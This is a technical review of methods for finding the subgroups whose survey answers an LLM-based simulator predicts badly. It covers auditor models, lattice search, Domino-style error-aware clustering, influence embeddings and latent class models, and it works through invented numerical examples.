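where $f(x)$ is the predicted answer for a person with attributes $x$, $y(x)$ is the real one, and $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. $\mathcal{C}$ is a collection of tests, each of which assigns every person a number from −1 to 1. When $c$ is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the left side is the group's share of the population times its mean residual. Including $-c$ as well covers groups whose residuals are negative.

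Checking each test in turn would amount to another lattice search, so we can instead train a second model, the auditor, to predict the residual from the attributes, and then use its predictions as $c$. If the result exceeds $\alpha$, the predictor fails the audit, and the largest predicted residuals identify the people for whom it fails. Kim and colleagues used a regression tree and ridge regression (a linear regression that keeps its weights small) as simple auditors. They then corrected the predictor using the auditor's output.

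On the invented survey, young churchgoers contribute $0.25 \times 0.40 = 0.10$, so the simulator fails for any tolerance below that. A regression tree finds them easily because the mean residual is +0.20 for the under-45s and zero for everyone else, so its first split is useful, unlike that of the tree fitted to right and wrong. Ridge regression can only add one amount for age and another for churchgoing. With little shrinkage, it would predict about +0.3 for young churchgoers, ranking them first, but also about −0.1 for older non-churchgoers, whose actual mean residual is zero.

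This method misses those older non-churchgoers. The simulator is wrong about 40% of them, but half of the errors go in each direction. Because the condition keeps the sign of the residual, these errors cancel, as they do in a topline, and the group contributes nothing.

Kim and colleagues prove that a low bias does guarantee a low error rate under certain conditions. For yes/no answers, the error in a group is at most

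$$\frac{2(\alpha + \tau)}{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the group's share of the population and $\tau$ measures how far the best test in $\mathcal{C}$ is from reproducing the group's real answers. If some recorded attribute separated the older non-churchgoers who want Sunday opening from those who don't, the auditor could split the group along it, and in each half the errors would all go one way. Without such an attribute, $\tau$ is large and the guarantee is worthless. An analyst could train the auditor on absolute errors instead, an adaptation that gives up the direction of the error and brings back the difficulty with the first split.

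### Choosing between them

The published tests of these methods use ordinary classifiers, such as ones that predict income, credit card fraud or the gender of a face. Adapting the methods to a simulator is easy because they need only each person's attributes and an error for that person (or, for SubROC, graded predictions and yes/no answers in place of the error).

Chung and colleagues planted failing groups by randomly flipping true labels, then compared how well different searches recovered them. Lattice search did best and a single decision tree came second. Both did much better than clustering similar cases without using the errors. Lattice search usually has more candidate groups to score, but it wasn't always slower, since a tree may need many levels to reach its fifth or tenth failing group. On a sample of 1 in 128 records, both methods gave mostly the same results as on the full data.

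The number of people in a survey limits the search more than computing time does. Forty attributes with five values each give about 1.2 million combinations of three conditions, which a computer can score. But in a survey of 5,000 people, the average combination would match only 40.

Lattice search gives the most readable results, usually one or two conditions. On the income data, a single tree needed four conditions to describe a slice of seven people. FreaAI keeps its descriptions short, but on one dataset its trees reported 306 slices with one or two attributes, which an analyst would then have to read. The auditor gives only a score for each person, so the analyst has to work out what the high-scoring people share. Its clear advantage for simulators is that it reports the direction of the error, so a pollster can learn that a group is simulated as too favorable, not just that it is simulated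 badly. It seems sensible to run an auditor on the signed residuals and a lattice search on the absolute errors, since the auditor gives the direction of the error and the lattice search gives readable descriptions of the groups.

### Every Pew subgroup with at least 20 people

*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on how simulators handle combinations of traits. It uses 15 surveys of Pew's American Trends Panel from 2017 to 2021, each with 67 to 128 questions and 2,524 to 10,221 respondents. It covers every group of at least 20 people defined by one, two or three of seven traits (age, gender, race, income, education, religion and party). There are 31 groups defined by one trait, 405 by two and 1,355 by three.

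Eight models then simulated the groups: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI; Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic; and Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, three small models that anyone can download. For each group and question, the model estimated how many of 1,000 hypothetical group members would choose each answer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 covered only two of the surveys, and GPT-4o did not simulate groups with three traits.

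The main question was whether a model that is told someone is Black and Republican uses both facts. Rennard and Xypolopoulos looked for the answer in the errors. Suppose that, on a question with three options, a model's percentages for Republicans are off by (+10, 0, −10) points, and those for Black respondents by (0, +10, −10). If it uses both traits, its errors for Black Republicans should resemble the sum, (+10, +10, −20). If it uses only party, they should resemble the first list. Errors of (+9, +1, −10) have a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the sum and 0.996 with party alone, so here party would win. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists have the same pattern, whatever their size.)

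They ran this comparison for every pair of traits on every question. The better single trait gave a closer match than the sum in 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. The two newest models did no better than the others, at 79.1% for GPT-5.5 and 77.8% for Claude Sonnet 5. Telling GPT-4o-mini to combine both traits, or to reason step by step, made almost no difference, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 the single trait gave the closer match even more often. With three traits, the sum of all three gave the best match in only 8% to 10% of cases.

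The 75% to 82% can't be compared with 50%, because the single-trait side enters two candidates and keeps the better one. To find out what chance would produce, Rennard and Xypolopoulos built artificial cases from GPT-4o-mini's real single-trait errors and the random variation between its repeated runs. When they made the errors add up exactly, a single trait still won 40.3% of the time. When they made only one trait count, it won 84.3%. GPT-4o-mini's actual figure was 78.4%, which is

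$$\frac{78.4 - 40.3}{84.3 - 40.3} \approx 0.87$$

of the way from combining traits to using only one. With each model's own variation in place of GPT-4o-mini's, the eight models scored between 0.83 and 0.95. A high score doesn't prove that a model ignored the other trait completely, because a very unequal weighting would look much the same.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos ran a similar test on real people, comparing how far each group's answers departed from the national ones. The sum of two traits' effects was the best match 44.4% of the time, close to the 49.3% expected from perfectly additive groups of the same sizes. For GPT-4o-mini's answers on the same groups, the sum was the best match only 9.3% of the time, compared with 29.7% if the model had combined the traits perfectly.

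The models kept the trait with the larger real effect on opinion in 53% to 58% of cases, only slightly more often than the 50% to 52% expected by chance. Race and religion had the strongest real effects, and the models discarded them too often. The five models with full coverage, pooled together, kept race 9.5 percentage points less often than its effect warranted, religion 5 points less often, and gender 12.5 points more often. GPT-4o-mini dropped minority traits (Black, Hispanic, Asian, atheist and Jewish) far too often and kept White too often. Llama-3.1-8B already discarded race and religion too often before its developers trained it to follow instructions, so that training can't have been the main cause, at least in that model.

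### Looking for a safe set of intersections

A user could simulate people with common combinations of traits and survey only those with unusual ones. This policy would work for the invented simulator above, which fails for exactly the people who don't fit a stereotype. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested the idea by comparing how often two traits occur together with how often they would if the traits were unrelated.

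After correcting for sampling noise, rare combinations of attributes were no harder to simulate than common ones, and if anything slightly easier. The rarest combinations had the largest raw errors, but rare groups are small, and sampling noise inflates the errors of small groups. Simulated Republican atheists, for example, had a raw error of 0.277, meaning that about 28% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real ones. Subtracting the expected noise of 0.099 leaves 0.178, which is less than the average for typical groups. Ranking the groups by raw error would therefore have wrongly suggested that unusual people were harder to simulate.

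Rennard and Xypolopoulos conclude that failure is uniform and that no subset of intersections is safe. That is too strong as a general claim, because they looked for a safe subset only by dividing the groups by typicality. Some other division might separate the good simulations from the bad, and a slice search is designed to find one. They computed an error for every group, but did not use an algorithm to search for the worst groups and then test those on new respondents. Their check on separate halves of the data used different questions but largely the same people. The study was also exploratory, and covers one country and surveys that are now at least five years old.

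With seven traits, a search can score every group, so the main difficulty is small samples. A single Pew survey contains only about thirty Black Republicans. Most of the error also seems to be present before any traits are combined. Rennard and Xypolopoulos estimated the survey answers of groups with two traits by adding up the real results for each trait, and their estimates were off by 0.062. GPT-4o-mini's simulations of the same groups were off by 0.238. Many of the failures found by searching combinations of traits could therefore already be visible for single traits. SubROC has an option that would help reduce this repetition by subtracting from each group's score the highest score of any broader group that contains it. A search would then report Black Republicans only if they were simulated worse than both Republicans and Black respondents.

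### Groups that the attributes do not separate

All these searches depend on the recorded attributes. Suppose one person in ten has had a bad experience in a hospital, that this person may be of any age, faith or region, and that the simulator is wrong about 80% of such people on questions about health care. If it is wrong about 10% of everyone else, the error is

$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.17$$

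in every group that the survey can define. Apart from chance findings, lattice search, the trees and the auditor would all come back empty. No rule built from these attributes does better than the average, so a faster search or a larger sample wouldn't help. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method, which can find "only issues for which data exists".

An audit can find an unlabeled group if the recorded attributes correlate with membership in it. Kim and colleagues audited a classifier that guesses gender from photographs, and gave the auditor neither race nor gender, only a numerical summary of each image. The three highest-scoring faces were all women, and after one round of correction the highest-scoring faces were all dark-skinned women. The classifier's original error for dark-skinned women was 39.8%, compared with 9.9% overall. The summary contained information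 about skin color because skin color is visible in a photograph, but a survey's demographic columns may contain no information about something like a bad week in a hospital. The merchants whom Semilattice's simulator predicted worst may be an example, since their demographics did not set them apart.

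## Clustering errors when no useful attributes are recorded

Survey answers can reveal experiences that the demographic columns don't record. For example, many people who have had a bad week in a hospital will mention hospitals if asked what worries them. To search the text of such answers, an analyst first computes an embedding of each one, a list of numbers that represents the text so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm can then group answers whose embeddings are close together. Ordinary clustering ignores the model's errors, so it may put 20 badly predicted people in the same cluster as 200 well predicted people who wrote about the same subject. Error-aware clustering groups cases by both their content and the model's errors.

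### Domino

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a three-step, error-aware method for classifiers of images and medical recordings. Later researchers usually compare their own methods with it.

The first step is to embed every case. For photographs, the embedding model was CLIP, which places images and text in the same space, so a picture of a dog is near the words "a photo of a dog".

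The second step fits a mixture model to the embedding $z_i$ of each case, its true label $y_i$ and the classifier's prediction $\hat{y}_i$. The mixture model assumes that every case belongs to one of $k$ clusters. Each cluster has its own center and spread in the embedding, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. Fitting means choosing all of these to maximize

$$\ell = \sum_{i} \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, \big[P(y_i \mid S_j)\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma}$$

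where $P(S_j)$ is the share of cases in cluster $j$, and $\gamma$ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. The fitting procedure estimates how probably each case belongs to each cluster, recomputes the clusters from those probabilities, and repeats.

This clustering produces clusters of correct predictions as well as clusters of mistakes. Eyuboglu and colleagues fitted 25 clusters and kept those whose mix of predictions differed most from their mix of true labels. Opposite errors can cancel here too, because a cluster with 30 wrong yeses and 30 wrong noes has the same mix of predictions as of labels, so the difference is zero. Starting the fit from clusters that each contain mostly one kind of result, such as wrong yeses, makes such mixtures less likely.

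The third step describes each cluster in words. Domino averages the embeddings in the cluster, subtracts the average embedding for the cluster's most common class, and searches a long list for the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. Without the subtraction, Domino might describe every cluster of cars as "car". *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, a tutorial by the same researchers, applies the method to a classifier that finds cars in photographs. Domino returned clusters of car interiors, off-road driving, vintage trucks, racecars and police vehicles, and one whose photographs seemed to have nothing in common.

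A simpler design appends the error to the embedding as one more number and then uses ordinary clustering. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often missed the failing groups, probably because one number among hundreds has little effect. *AIA²* (2026) addresses the same problem by multiplying the model's predictions by a weight before appending them to a text embedding.

### What the weight on errors does

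Suppose a model reads one comment from each of 300 dissatisfied hospital patients and guesses whether the patient was satisfied. A hundred comments complain about parking, a hundred complain plainly about waiting times, and a hundred complain sarcastically about waiting times ("Only nine hours. Marvelous."). The model misjudges 10% of the parking comments, 10% of the plain ones and 90% of the sarcastic ones.

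Let the embedding be a single number, centered on 0 for parking, 4 for plain complaints about waiting and 7 for sarcastic ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each kind and the errors spread evenly. The true label is the same for everybody, so it plays no part. With two clusters, each possible division has a cost of

$$\text{scatter} + \gamma \times \text{mixing}$$

where scatter measures how badly the clusters fit the embedding, and mixing how badly they separate right predictions from wrong ones. Both come from the formula above with its sign reversed, on the simplifying assumption that each comment belongs wholly to one cluster. The table gives scatter relative to the best division, and the lowest total wins.

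| Division | Error in the two clusters | Scatter | Mixing | Total at γ = 0 | Total at γ = 1 | Total at γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking / all waiting | 10%, 50% | 0 | 171 | 0 | 171 | 1,711 |
| Sarcastic / all others | 90%, 10% | 43 | 98 | 43 | 141 | 1,018 |
| Wrong / right | 100%, 0% | 152 | 0 | 152 | 152 | 152 |

At 0, the clusters reflect only the subject of the comments, and the simulator predicts half of the waiting cluster well. At 1, the sarcastic comments form their own cluster, which is what an analyst would want. At 10, the clusters only separate correct predictions from incorrect ones, so the analyst learns nothing new.

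Eyuboglu and colleagues nevertheless set $\gamma$ to 10 in their experiments, and used 20 and 40 in the tutorial. Real embeddings have many dimensions (Domino compresses large ones to 128), and scatter adds up across them, so the errors need more weight to have any influence. If a hundred dimensions each separated the comments as well as the one in this example, even a $\gamma$ of 10 would group the comments by subject. No single value suits every dataset, and they advise lowering $\gamma$ when the clusters look incoherent and raising it when the error in them is no higher than elsewhere.

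### How often Domino finds a known failure

To measure this, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 1,235 classifiers so that each would fail on a group they had chosen. For example, they trained a necktie detector on photographs in which people with neckties usually wore glasses. The detector was right for 99.1% of people without neckties, but for only 51.9% of those without neckties who wore glasses. Domino found this group, and the ten photographs it ranked highest all belonged to the group.

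Across all the classifiers, Domino found 36% of the planted groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Because it missed most of them, its failure to find a failing group is weak evidence that a model has none. On photographs, accuracy among the ten top-ranked cases was nearly 15 points higher with embeddings from general-purpose image models than with the classifier's own internal activations. This helps auditors of commercial simulators, who usually lack access to the activations.

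Domino ranked the exact name of the planted group first in about 35% of cases. Even a fitting name can mislead, because the cluster may contain only some of the cases the name describes. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) points out that a model that fails on a cluster often does no worse than usual on the whole group that matches the description. An analyst who sees a cluster named "car interiors" should therefore collect all the photographs of car interiors and measure the error on them.

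### Three meanings of coherence

Domino treats a cluster as coherent if its members lie close to a common center. This works badly when a group varies gradually from one extreme to the other. For example, comments about waiting might range from mild to furious, with each comment resembling the next even though the mildest and most furious have little in common.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, therefore measure coherence along the shape that the data form. They link each case to its nearest neighbors in the embedding and count the links inside a slice $S$:

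$$MC(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i,j \in S} q_{ij}$$

Here $q_{ij}$ is 1 if case $j$ is among the nearest neighbors of case $i$, and 0 otherwise. A long chain of similar comments can score well on this measure, even though its ends are far apart.

They tested the two meanings on photographs of celebrities. Blond men should form a more coherent group than blond people in general, because they share one more trait. But the blond men had a higher variance in the embedding, at 39.6 against 36.2, so closeness to a center gave the wrong order. Compactness gave the expected order for every such pair of groups.

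Yu and colleagues then search for the slice directly. They give each case a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and maximize

$$\sum_i w_i l_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n$$

where $l_i$ is the error on case $i$, $\lambda$ sets the importance of coherence, and $\alpha$ is the largest share of the $n$ cases that the slice may contain. On 886 of the planted failures from the Domino benchmark, between 47% and 61% of the ten top-ranked cases belonged to the planted group, depending on the kind of failure. For Domino, the range was 36% to 53%. The search has a drawback, which is that adding a case never lowers the total, so it fills its quota of $\alpha n$ cases even when the model has no failing group.

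They also tried it on a classifier of toxic online comments. Among comments that really were toxic, the classifier's accuracy was 61.2% overall and 25.2% in the slice. Most of the sampled comments in that slice defended minority groups, and the classifier had apparently learned to treat such comments as harmless. The evidence for this interpretation is thin, because they gave ChatGPT ten comments from the slice and ten from the whole category, then checked its answer by eye.

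A third meaning concerns the cause of the errors. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, call a slice coherent if the model is "wrong for the same reason" about all its members. They look for the reason in the training data, using influence functions, which estimate how much the error on a test case would change if the model had learned without a particular training example. For a training example $z'$ and a test case $z$, the estimate is

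$$I(z', z) = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which a case would push the model's parameters, and $H$ describes how sharply the training error curves around their current values. Two test cases count as similar if the same training examples help or harm both. Listing the influence of every training example would take too many numbers, so InfEmbed, the method of Wang and colleagues, compresses each case's list to about a hundred numbers and clusters the cases by those. It beat Domino in eight of nine combinations of data type and failure type on the same benchmark.

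One of InfEmbed's slices shows how the three meanings can conflict. When applied to a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, InfEmbed put vine snakes and analog clocks in the same slice. Wang and colleagues found that the training photographs that contributed most to these errors all contained a clock hand. The classifier evidently does not distinguish well between thin snakes and clock hands.

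Snakes and clocks would make a poor cluster if clusters are defined by closeness to a center, because an embedding of what the photographs show should place them far apart. Compactness doesn't rule out the combination, since it counts links and ignores gaps. If every snake has five links to other snakes and every clock has five to other clocks, the score is 5 for the snakes, for the clocks and for both together. Only the third meaning gives a positive reason to treat them as one failure. An analyst who wants to warn users about a group needs one that people can describe, so closeness or compactness is probably the better choice. A developer trying to repair the model would rather have the snakes and clocks together.

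Influence functions require the model's parameters and training data, which an outside auditor of a commercial language model doesn't have. A reward model's developer has both and could in principle apply InfEmbed to the model's disagreements with human raters. For other simulators, an auditor can have a language model explain each error and then cluster the explanations, as *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) does for errors in generated text. But the explanations are guesses, and errors on the same cases can have several possible causes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge tended to be wrong about the same cases. Overly literal reading, conventions missing from the instructions and similarities in training could each have contributed, and the data could not separate their effects.

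### Asking a person about a few cases

Another approach lets a human annotator decide what makes a group of errors coherent. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) start from a few errors that the annotator has marked as belonging to a slice or not. They train a small classifier on these marks, ask the annotator about a case the classifier is uncertain about, retrain it, and repeat. They aim to learn the boundaries of the slice with as few questions as possible.

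They tested this on a large collection of online comments labeled for toxicity. The slices were categories already recorded in the dataset, such as comments about women or Christians and comments that readers marked "disagree". They used these labels in place of an annotator. The small classifier received the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a freely available language model, either directly or after a sparse autoencoder broke them into more interpretable features.

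For the "disagree" slice, a small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available labels (2%). A linear classifier using the sparse features needed 1,000 labels to reach 83.0%. Labeling uncertain cases worked better than labeling random ones. Slices based on identity needed only a few hundred labels, probably because their comments share obvious words. In the linear classifier's tests, results for "disagree" and "sad" improved little with fewer than 1,000 labels.

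These accuracies depend on how common a slice is. If 15% of comments belong to it, a classifier that always answers no is right 85% of the time. The experiment shows only that the method can recover a known category. Zhang and colleagues did not show that a toxicity model makes more errors in these categories. Real annotators would also have to recognize a pattern that nobody had named. The slow results for reactions are discouraging for work on simulators, because people who share an opinion may not share any vocabulary.

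### Adapting the method to a simulator

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run error-aware clustering on the errors of a simulator of human judgment. The procedure below is therefore an adaptation, and nobody has tested it on this problem.

Dahiya's work on the simulator of small merchants comes closest. Dahiya trained an embedding to place samples of the same person's writing close together, assigned each text to the nearest of a set of well-documented people, and measured the simulator's error in each cluster. The errors did not influence the clusters, so this corresponds to a $\gamma$ of zero. A language model had inferred the true answers from the merchants' writing, so they were not ordinary survey responses. Dahiya also dropped 20 of the 420 trained clusters because their models had failed to learn, so the 50 worst clusters, whose demographics looked ordinary, were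 only the worst of the remaining 400.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) clusters real and simulated respondents separately by their answers, rather than by the simulation's errors, and finds that the two sets of clusters agree only weakly. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) looks for a reward model's failures by generating altered responses, and does not cluster the model's disagreements with people.

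Domino needs a true label and a predicted label from a short list of classes. For a simulator, the residual $r_i$ can replace both, which gives

$$\ell = \sum_{i} \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, \big[\mathcal{N}(r_i;\, m_j, s_j^2)\big]^{\gamma}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal density, and $m_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the residuals in cluster $j$. Keeping the sign lets people whom the simulator places too high form a different cluster from those it places too low. The analyst would then examine the clusters where $m_j$ is farthest from zero. A cluster with a mean near zero but a large $s_j$ also deserves attention, because its errors are large and go in both directions.

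Survey answers take only a few values, so a cluster can form in which every residual is exactly +1. Its standard deviation $s_j$ is then zero and its density infinite, so the fitting procedure would choose it over any useful cluster. Setting a minimum for $s_j$ prevents this. Averaging each person's residuals over several related items also helps, and reduces the noise from inconsistent answers.

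The method of Yu and colleagues needs less adaptation because it accepts any measure of error. The absolute residual can serve as $l_i$. To keep the direction of the error, the analyst could run the search twice, once counting only the answers that the simulator overestimated and once counting only those it underestimated.

A person's cluster must not depend on the answer under test, as with rules built from recorded attributes. The residual can help form the clusters, but the analyst should then assign new people by their embeddings alone, using $P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)$. If the high error disappears under this rule, the cluster only grouped mistakes together.

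Surveys are also small for clustering. The Domino experiments used tens of thousands of cases, but dividing a survey of 1,000 people into 25 clusters would leave an average of 40 people in each. An analyst would need fewer clusters and an embedding compressed to far fewer than 128 dimensions.

### What to embed

The demographic profile in the simulator's prompt is the easiest text to obtain but the least useful, because everyone with the same profile gets the same embedding. Any group found this way is therefore a combination of recorded attributes, which lattice search could have found and described more clearly. If $\gamma$ is high, the fit may split people with identical profiles by their residuals, but the split disappears when the analyst assigns people by embedding alone.

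Embedding the simulator's own answers or explanations has much the same effect, even for digital twins built from hundreds of facts. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that the answers from twins with full personal records were closer to those from twins given only demographics than to the real people's answers. Suchecki and Florès report that, in a further analysis of the Twin-2K-500 twins, a few profile variables predicted the twins' answers better than they predicted the people's. Clusters of simulated text would therefore mostly reflect demographics, so the material to embed has to come from the people themselves.

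Free-text answers are the most promising source for the hospital example. Suppose 100 of 1,000 respondents have had the bad experience, and 60 of them mention hospitals when asked about their worries, as do 30 other people. With the error rates from before, 80% for people with the experience and 10% for everyone else, the cluster of 90 has an error of

$$\frac{60 \times 0.8 + 30 \times 0.1}{90} \approx 0.57$$

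against 13% for the other 910 respondents. The cluster misses 40 of the people it should contain, but it reveals a failure that no demographic column could. The text should answer an earlier or separate question. If people are explaining the very answer under test, "I said no because..." reveals that answer, and the clusters may simply separate yes from no.

However, similar wording doesn't guarantee similar reasoning. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) compared people's explanations of their opinions about advertising with those of their digital twins, using both embedding similarity and a language model's ratings of how well the twin's reasoning matched. The ratings predicted the accuracy of the twin's answers but did not significantly predict embedding similarity. A cluster of explanations with similar embeddings may therefore share a topic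 but not the same reasoning.

The other human source is past answers, which many surveys have even when they collect no free text. Each person's answers to earlier questions, put on a common scale, can serve as the embedding. People with similar opinions then lie close together, even if they would explain those opinions in different words. The earlier questions must exclude the item under test and any near-copy of it. They can reveal a group only if its members answered at least some of them differently from other people.

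## Groups defined by what people think

An analyst who clusters people by their past answers may be looking for one of several kinds of group, including opinion-based groups and latent classes. An opinion-based group is a set of people who share an opinion and identify with one another because of it, such as residents campaigning against a new airport. The term comes from social psychology, where Bliuc, McGarty and colleagues (2007) used it to study commitment to political action. A latent class is a set of people whose answers follow a similar pattern. A statistical model infers the class from those answers, and the members may not know they have anything in common.

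The last possibility is a group whose members link their opinions in an unusual way. In the United States, people who want lower taxes also tend to oppose abortion. Someone who wants lower taxes and legal abortion and someone who wants higher taxes and an abortion ban disagree on both questions, but neither follows this pattern. Baldassarri and Goldberg (2014) grouped American voters by how their opinions were linked instead of by the opinions they held. One group, the "alternatives", did not connect economic and moral questions the way the parties do.

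A simulator that guesses people's views on abortion from their views on taxes would be wrong about a voter who is liberal on taxes and conservative on abortion, and also about a voter with the reverse views. Their residuals have opposite signs and cancel, and ordinary clustering separates the two voters because they gave opposite answers. To group them, an analyst could code liberal answers as +1 and conservative ones as −1, multiply each person's answers to an economic and a moral question, and cluster on the product. The product is −1 for both voters and +1 for everyone whose two answers are both liberal or both conservative. If abortion is the question under test, the moral question has to be a different one, such as assisted dying.

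### Two camps in every demographic cell

The people with a bad hospital experience showed that a badly simulated group can escape every demographic table. The same argument applies to camps of opinion, and it has four premises:

1. People belong to camp A or camp B, and the camps answer some set of questions differently.
2. The camps are unrelated to the recorded attributes, so 30% of every demographic cell belongs to B.
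3. The simulator sees only those attributes, so it cannot tell two people with the same profile apart.
4. It gives everyone the more common answer, which is A's.

For any group that the attributes can define, the error is then

$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.30$$

The error is 30% in every row of the table and every combination of rows, but it is 0% in camp A and 100% in camp B.

The camps' error rates can also differ with a less crude simulator. Suppose it gives B's answer to a random share $q$ of people. The error is then $q$ in camp A and $1-q$ in camp B, which always add up to 100%. At $q = 0.3$ the simulated percentages are exactly right, both overall and in every crosstab, but the simulator is wrong about 30% of A and 70% of B. No simulator restricted to those attributes could be right about both camps. The failure comes from missing information, so the fix is to ask people another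 question rather than use a better model.

Premise 2 will rarely hold exactly. Suppose camp B makes up 40% of country people and 20% of city people, and half the population lives in each place. The simulator's error rate is then 40% in the country and 20% in the city, and a lattice search may well report "country people" as the failing group. That finding is true, but it describes the badly simulated people poorly, because the simulator is right about 60% of country people and a third of camp B lives in the city.

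### Is B just the people the simulator got wrong?

The analyst assigns people to camps using one set of questions and measures the simulator's error on another. If the analyst used the same question for both, B would be the trivial slice, because sorting people by whether they gave B's answer would also sort them by whether the simulator was wrong.

An invented example shows how much this changes. B's members give a B-type answer to any question with probability 0.8, and A's members do so with probability 0.2. The analyst assigns people to B if they gave at least three B-type answers to five earlier questions, then looks at a sixth question, on which the simulator gives everyone A's answer. A second population has no camps, and everyone in it gives a B-type answer with probability 0.38, independently on each question. The overall error is 38% in both populations.

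| Assign people by | Error in "B" and "A", real camps | Error in "B" and "A", no camps |
|---|---|---|
| Their answer to the sixth question | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| Their answers to the five earlier questions | 72%, 22% | 38%, 38% |

Sorting people by the answer being tested produces the same large gap whether or not the camps exist. Sorting them by earlier answers produces a smaller gap, but only if the camps exist, so finding one is evidence that they do. The analyst still needs to test the group on new respondents.

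In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) group people who rate texts. They randomly divide each person's ratings in two, use one part to choose the person's group, and test predictions on the other. They were predicting the human ratings rather than auditing a separate simulator, so using the same division for an audit is an adaptation of their method.

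Separate questions don't rule out every false group. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read. If agreeing is always the B-type answer, they will end up in B and give B's answer to the sixth question too, even though they don't share an opinion. Choosing questions so that B's answer is sometimes "agree" and sometimes "disagree" removes most of this effect.

### When the simulator has already seen the past answers

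Premise 3 fails for a digital twin whose prompt includes its subject's earlier answers. If those answers reveal the subject's camp, the prompt contains enough information to predict B's members correctly. A high error in B then has a different explanation, which is that the twin did not use that information.

Twins do seem to underuse the information they are given, as those in Twin-2K-500 did. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) tested this more directly by giving language models eight of a respondent's earlier answers and a demographic profile, then asking for the person's answers to other questions in the same survey. In one condition, the profile came from another respondent chosen at random. Grouping the synthetic answers by these wrong profiles revealed more group differences than grouping them by the respondents' real attributes. So a Democrat's twin that is labeled Republican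 will tend to show the differences expected of a Republican, even when its prompt includes eight of the Democrat's own answers.

The experiment used two American surveys, one on economic inequality and one on national identity, and eleven downloadable models. It shows that labels drive the differences between groups of synthetic answers, but the models may still have made some use of the earlier answers. The demographic record added little to predictions for individuals. In an audit, it makes sense to compare the twin with a simple statistical model given the same past answers. If that model predicts B's members well and the twin doesn't, the past answers contained useful information that the twin failed to use.

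### Latent class models

The five-question rule in the example worked because its author knew which answers were B's. With real data, the analyst has to discover the camps and their typical answers together, which is what a latent class model does. It assumes that the population consists of $C$ classes and that, within a class, a person's answers to different questions are independent. For a person $p$ with answers $y_{p1}, y_{p2}, \dots$,

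$$P(y_p) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \pi_c \prod_i P(y_{pi} \mid c)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of people in class $c$, and $P(y_{pi} \mid c)$ is the share of that class who give answer $y_{pi}$ to question $i$. Fitting means choosing the shares that make the observed answers most probable. The model is a close relative of the mixture in Domino, with survey answers in place of the embedding and no term for the simulator's errors.

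Once the model is fitted, the probability that a person belongs to class $c$ is

$$P(c \mid y_p) = \frac{\pi_c \prod_i P(y_{pi} \mid c)}{P(y_p)}$$

In the two-camp example, a person with three B-type answers out of five has a 63% probability of belonging to B. With four the probability is 96%, and with two it is 10%. The cutoff of three therefore put some people in B who were close to a coin toss. An analyst can avoid the cutoff by weighting each person's error by the probability of membership:

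$$E(c) = \frac{\sum_p P(c \mid y_p)\, e_p}{\sum_p P(c \mid y_p)}$$

Here $e_p$ is the simulator's error for person $p$ on the questions kept for scoring. The product leaves out any grouping question the person skipped, which is safe only if people don't skip questions for reasons related to their class.

The model's weak point is that it assumes answers are independent within a class. Two questions about the same tax will have related answers even among people who otherwise think alike, and the model can fit that relation only by adding another class, which then describes two similar questions instead of a kind of person.

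### Grouping raters by agreement

Raters of texts seldom all see the same items, so their answers are harder to compare than survey answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compares raters in pairs. For each pair, it computes how often the two people agreed on the texts they both labeled, corrected for chance agreement. The distance between two people is one minus this score, and an ordinary clustering algorithm groups those who are close. In a collection of posts in Nigerian Pidgin, the method divided the eleven people who had labeled sentiment into groups of three, three and five. Each group then gets its own label for every text, by majority vote within the group.

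Belay and colleagues trained models on the group labels for 15 sentiment, emotion and hate speech datasets in which clustering applied. In their simplest comparison, combining one model per group beat both combining one model per person and using a single model trained on the overall majority label, each on 11 of the 15 datasets. Part of the advantage came from having more data per model, since some people had labeled few texts.

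Those scores are little help in judging how well a model captures minority views, because every test treated the majority's label as the correct answer. A group that reliably disagreed with the majority would be counted as wrong, and so would a model that reproduced its disagreement perfectly. An auditor can use the same groups but would need to compare the simulator's answers for each group with that group's own labels.

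The earlier *Voices in a Crowd* (Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas, 2024) trains a neural network to predict how each person will label each text, instead of comparing raters directly. The network receives the text and an anonymous identifier for the person, but no demographics. Its last internal layer serves as an embedding of that person's reaction to that text, and these embeddings are then clustered. The method uses demographics only afterwards, to see whose "voices" the clusters contain. The paper tests this on 784 people who judged whether sentences from the news were biased and 398 who judged opinions about global warming.

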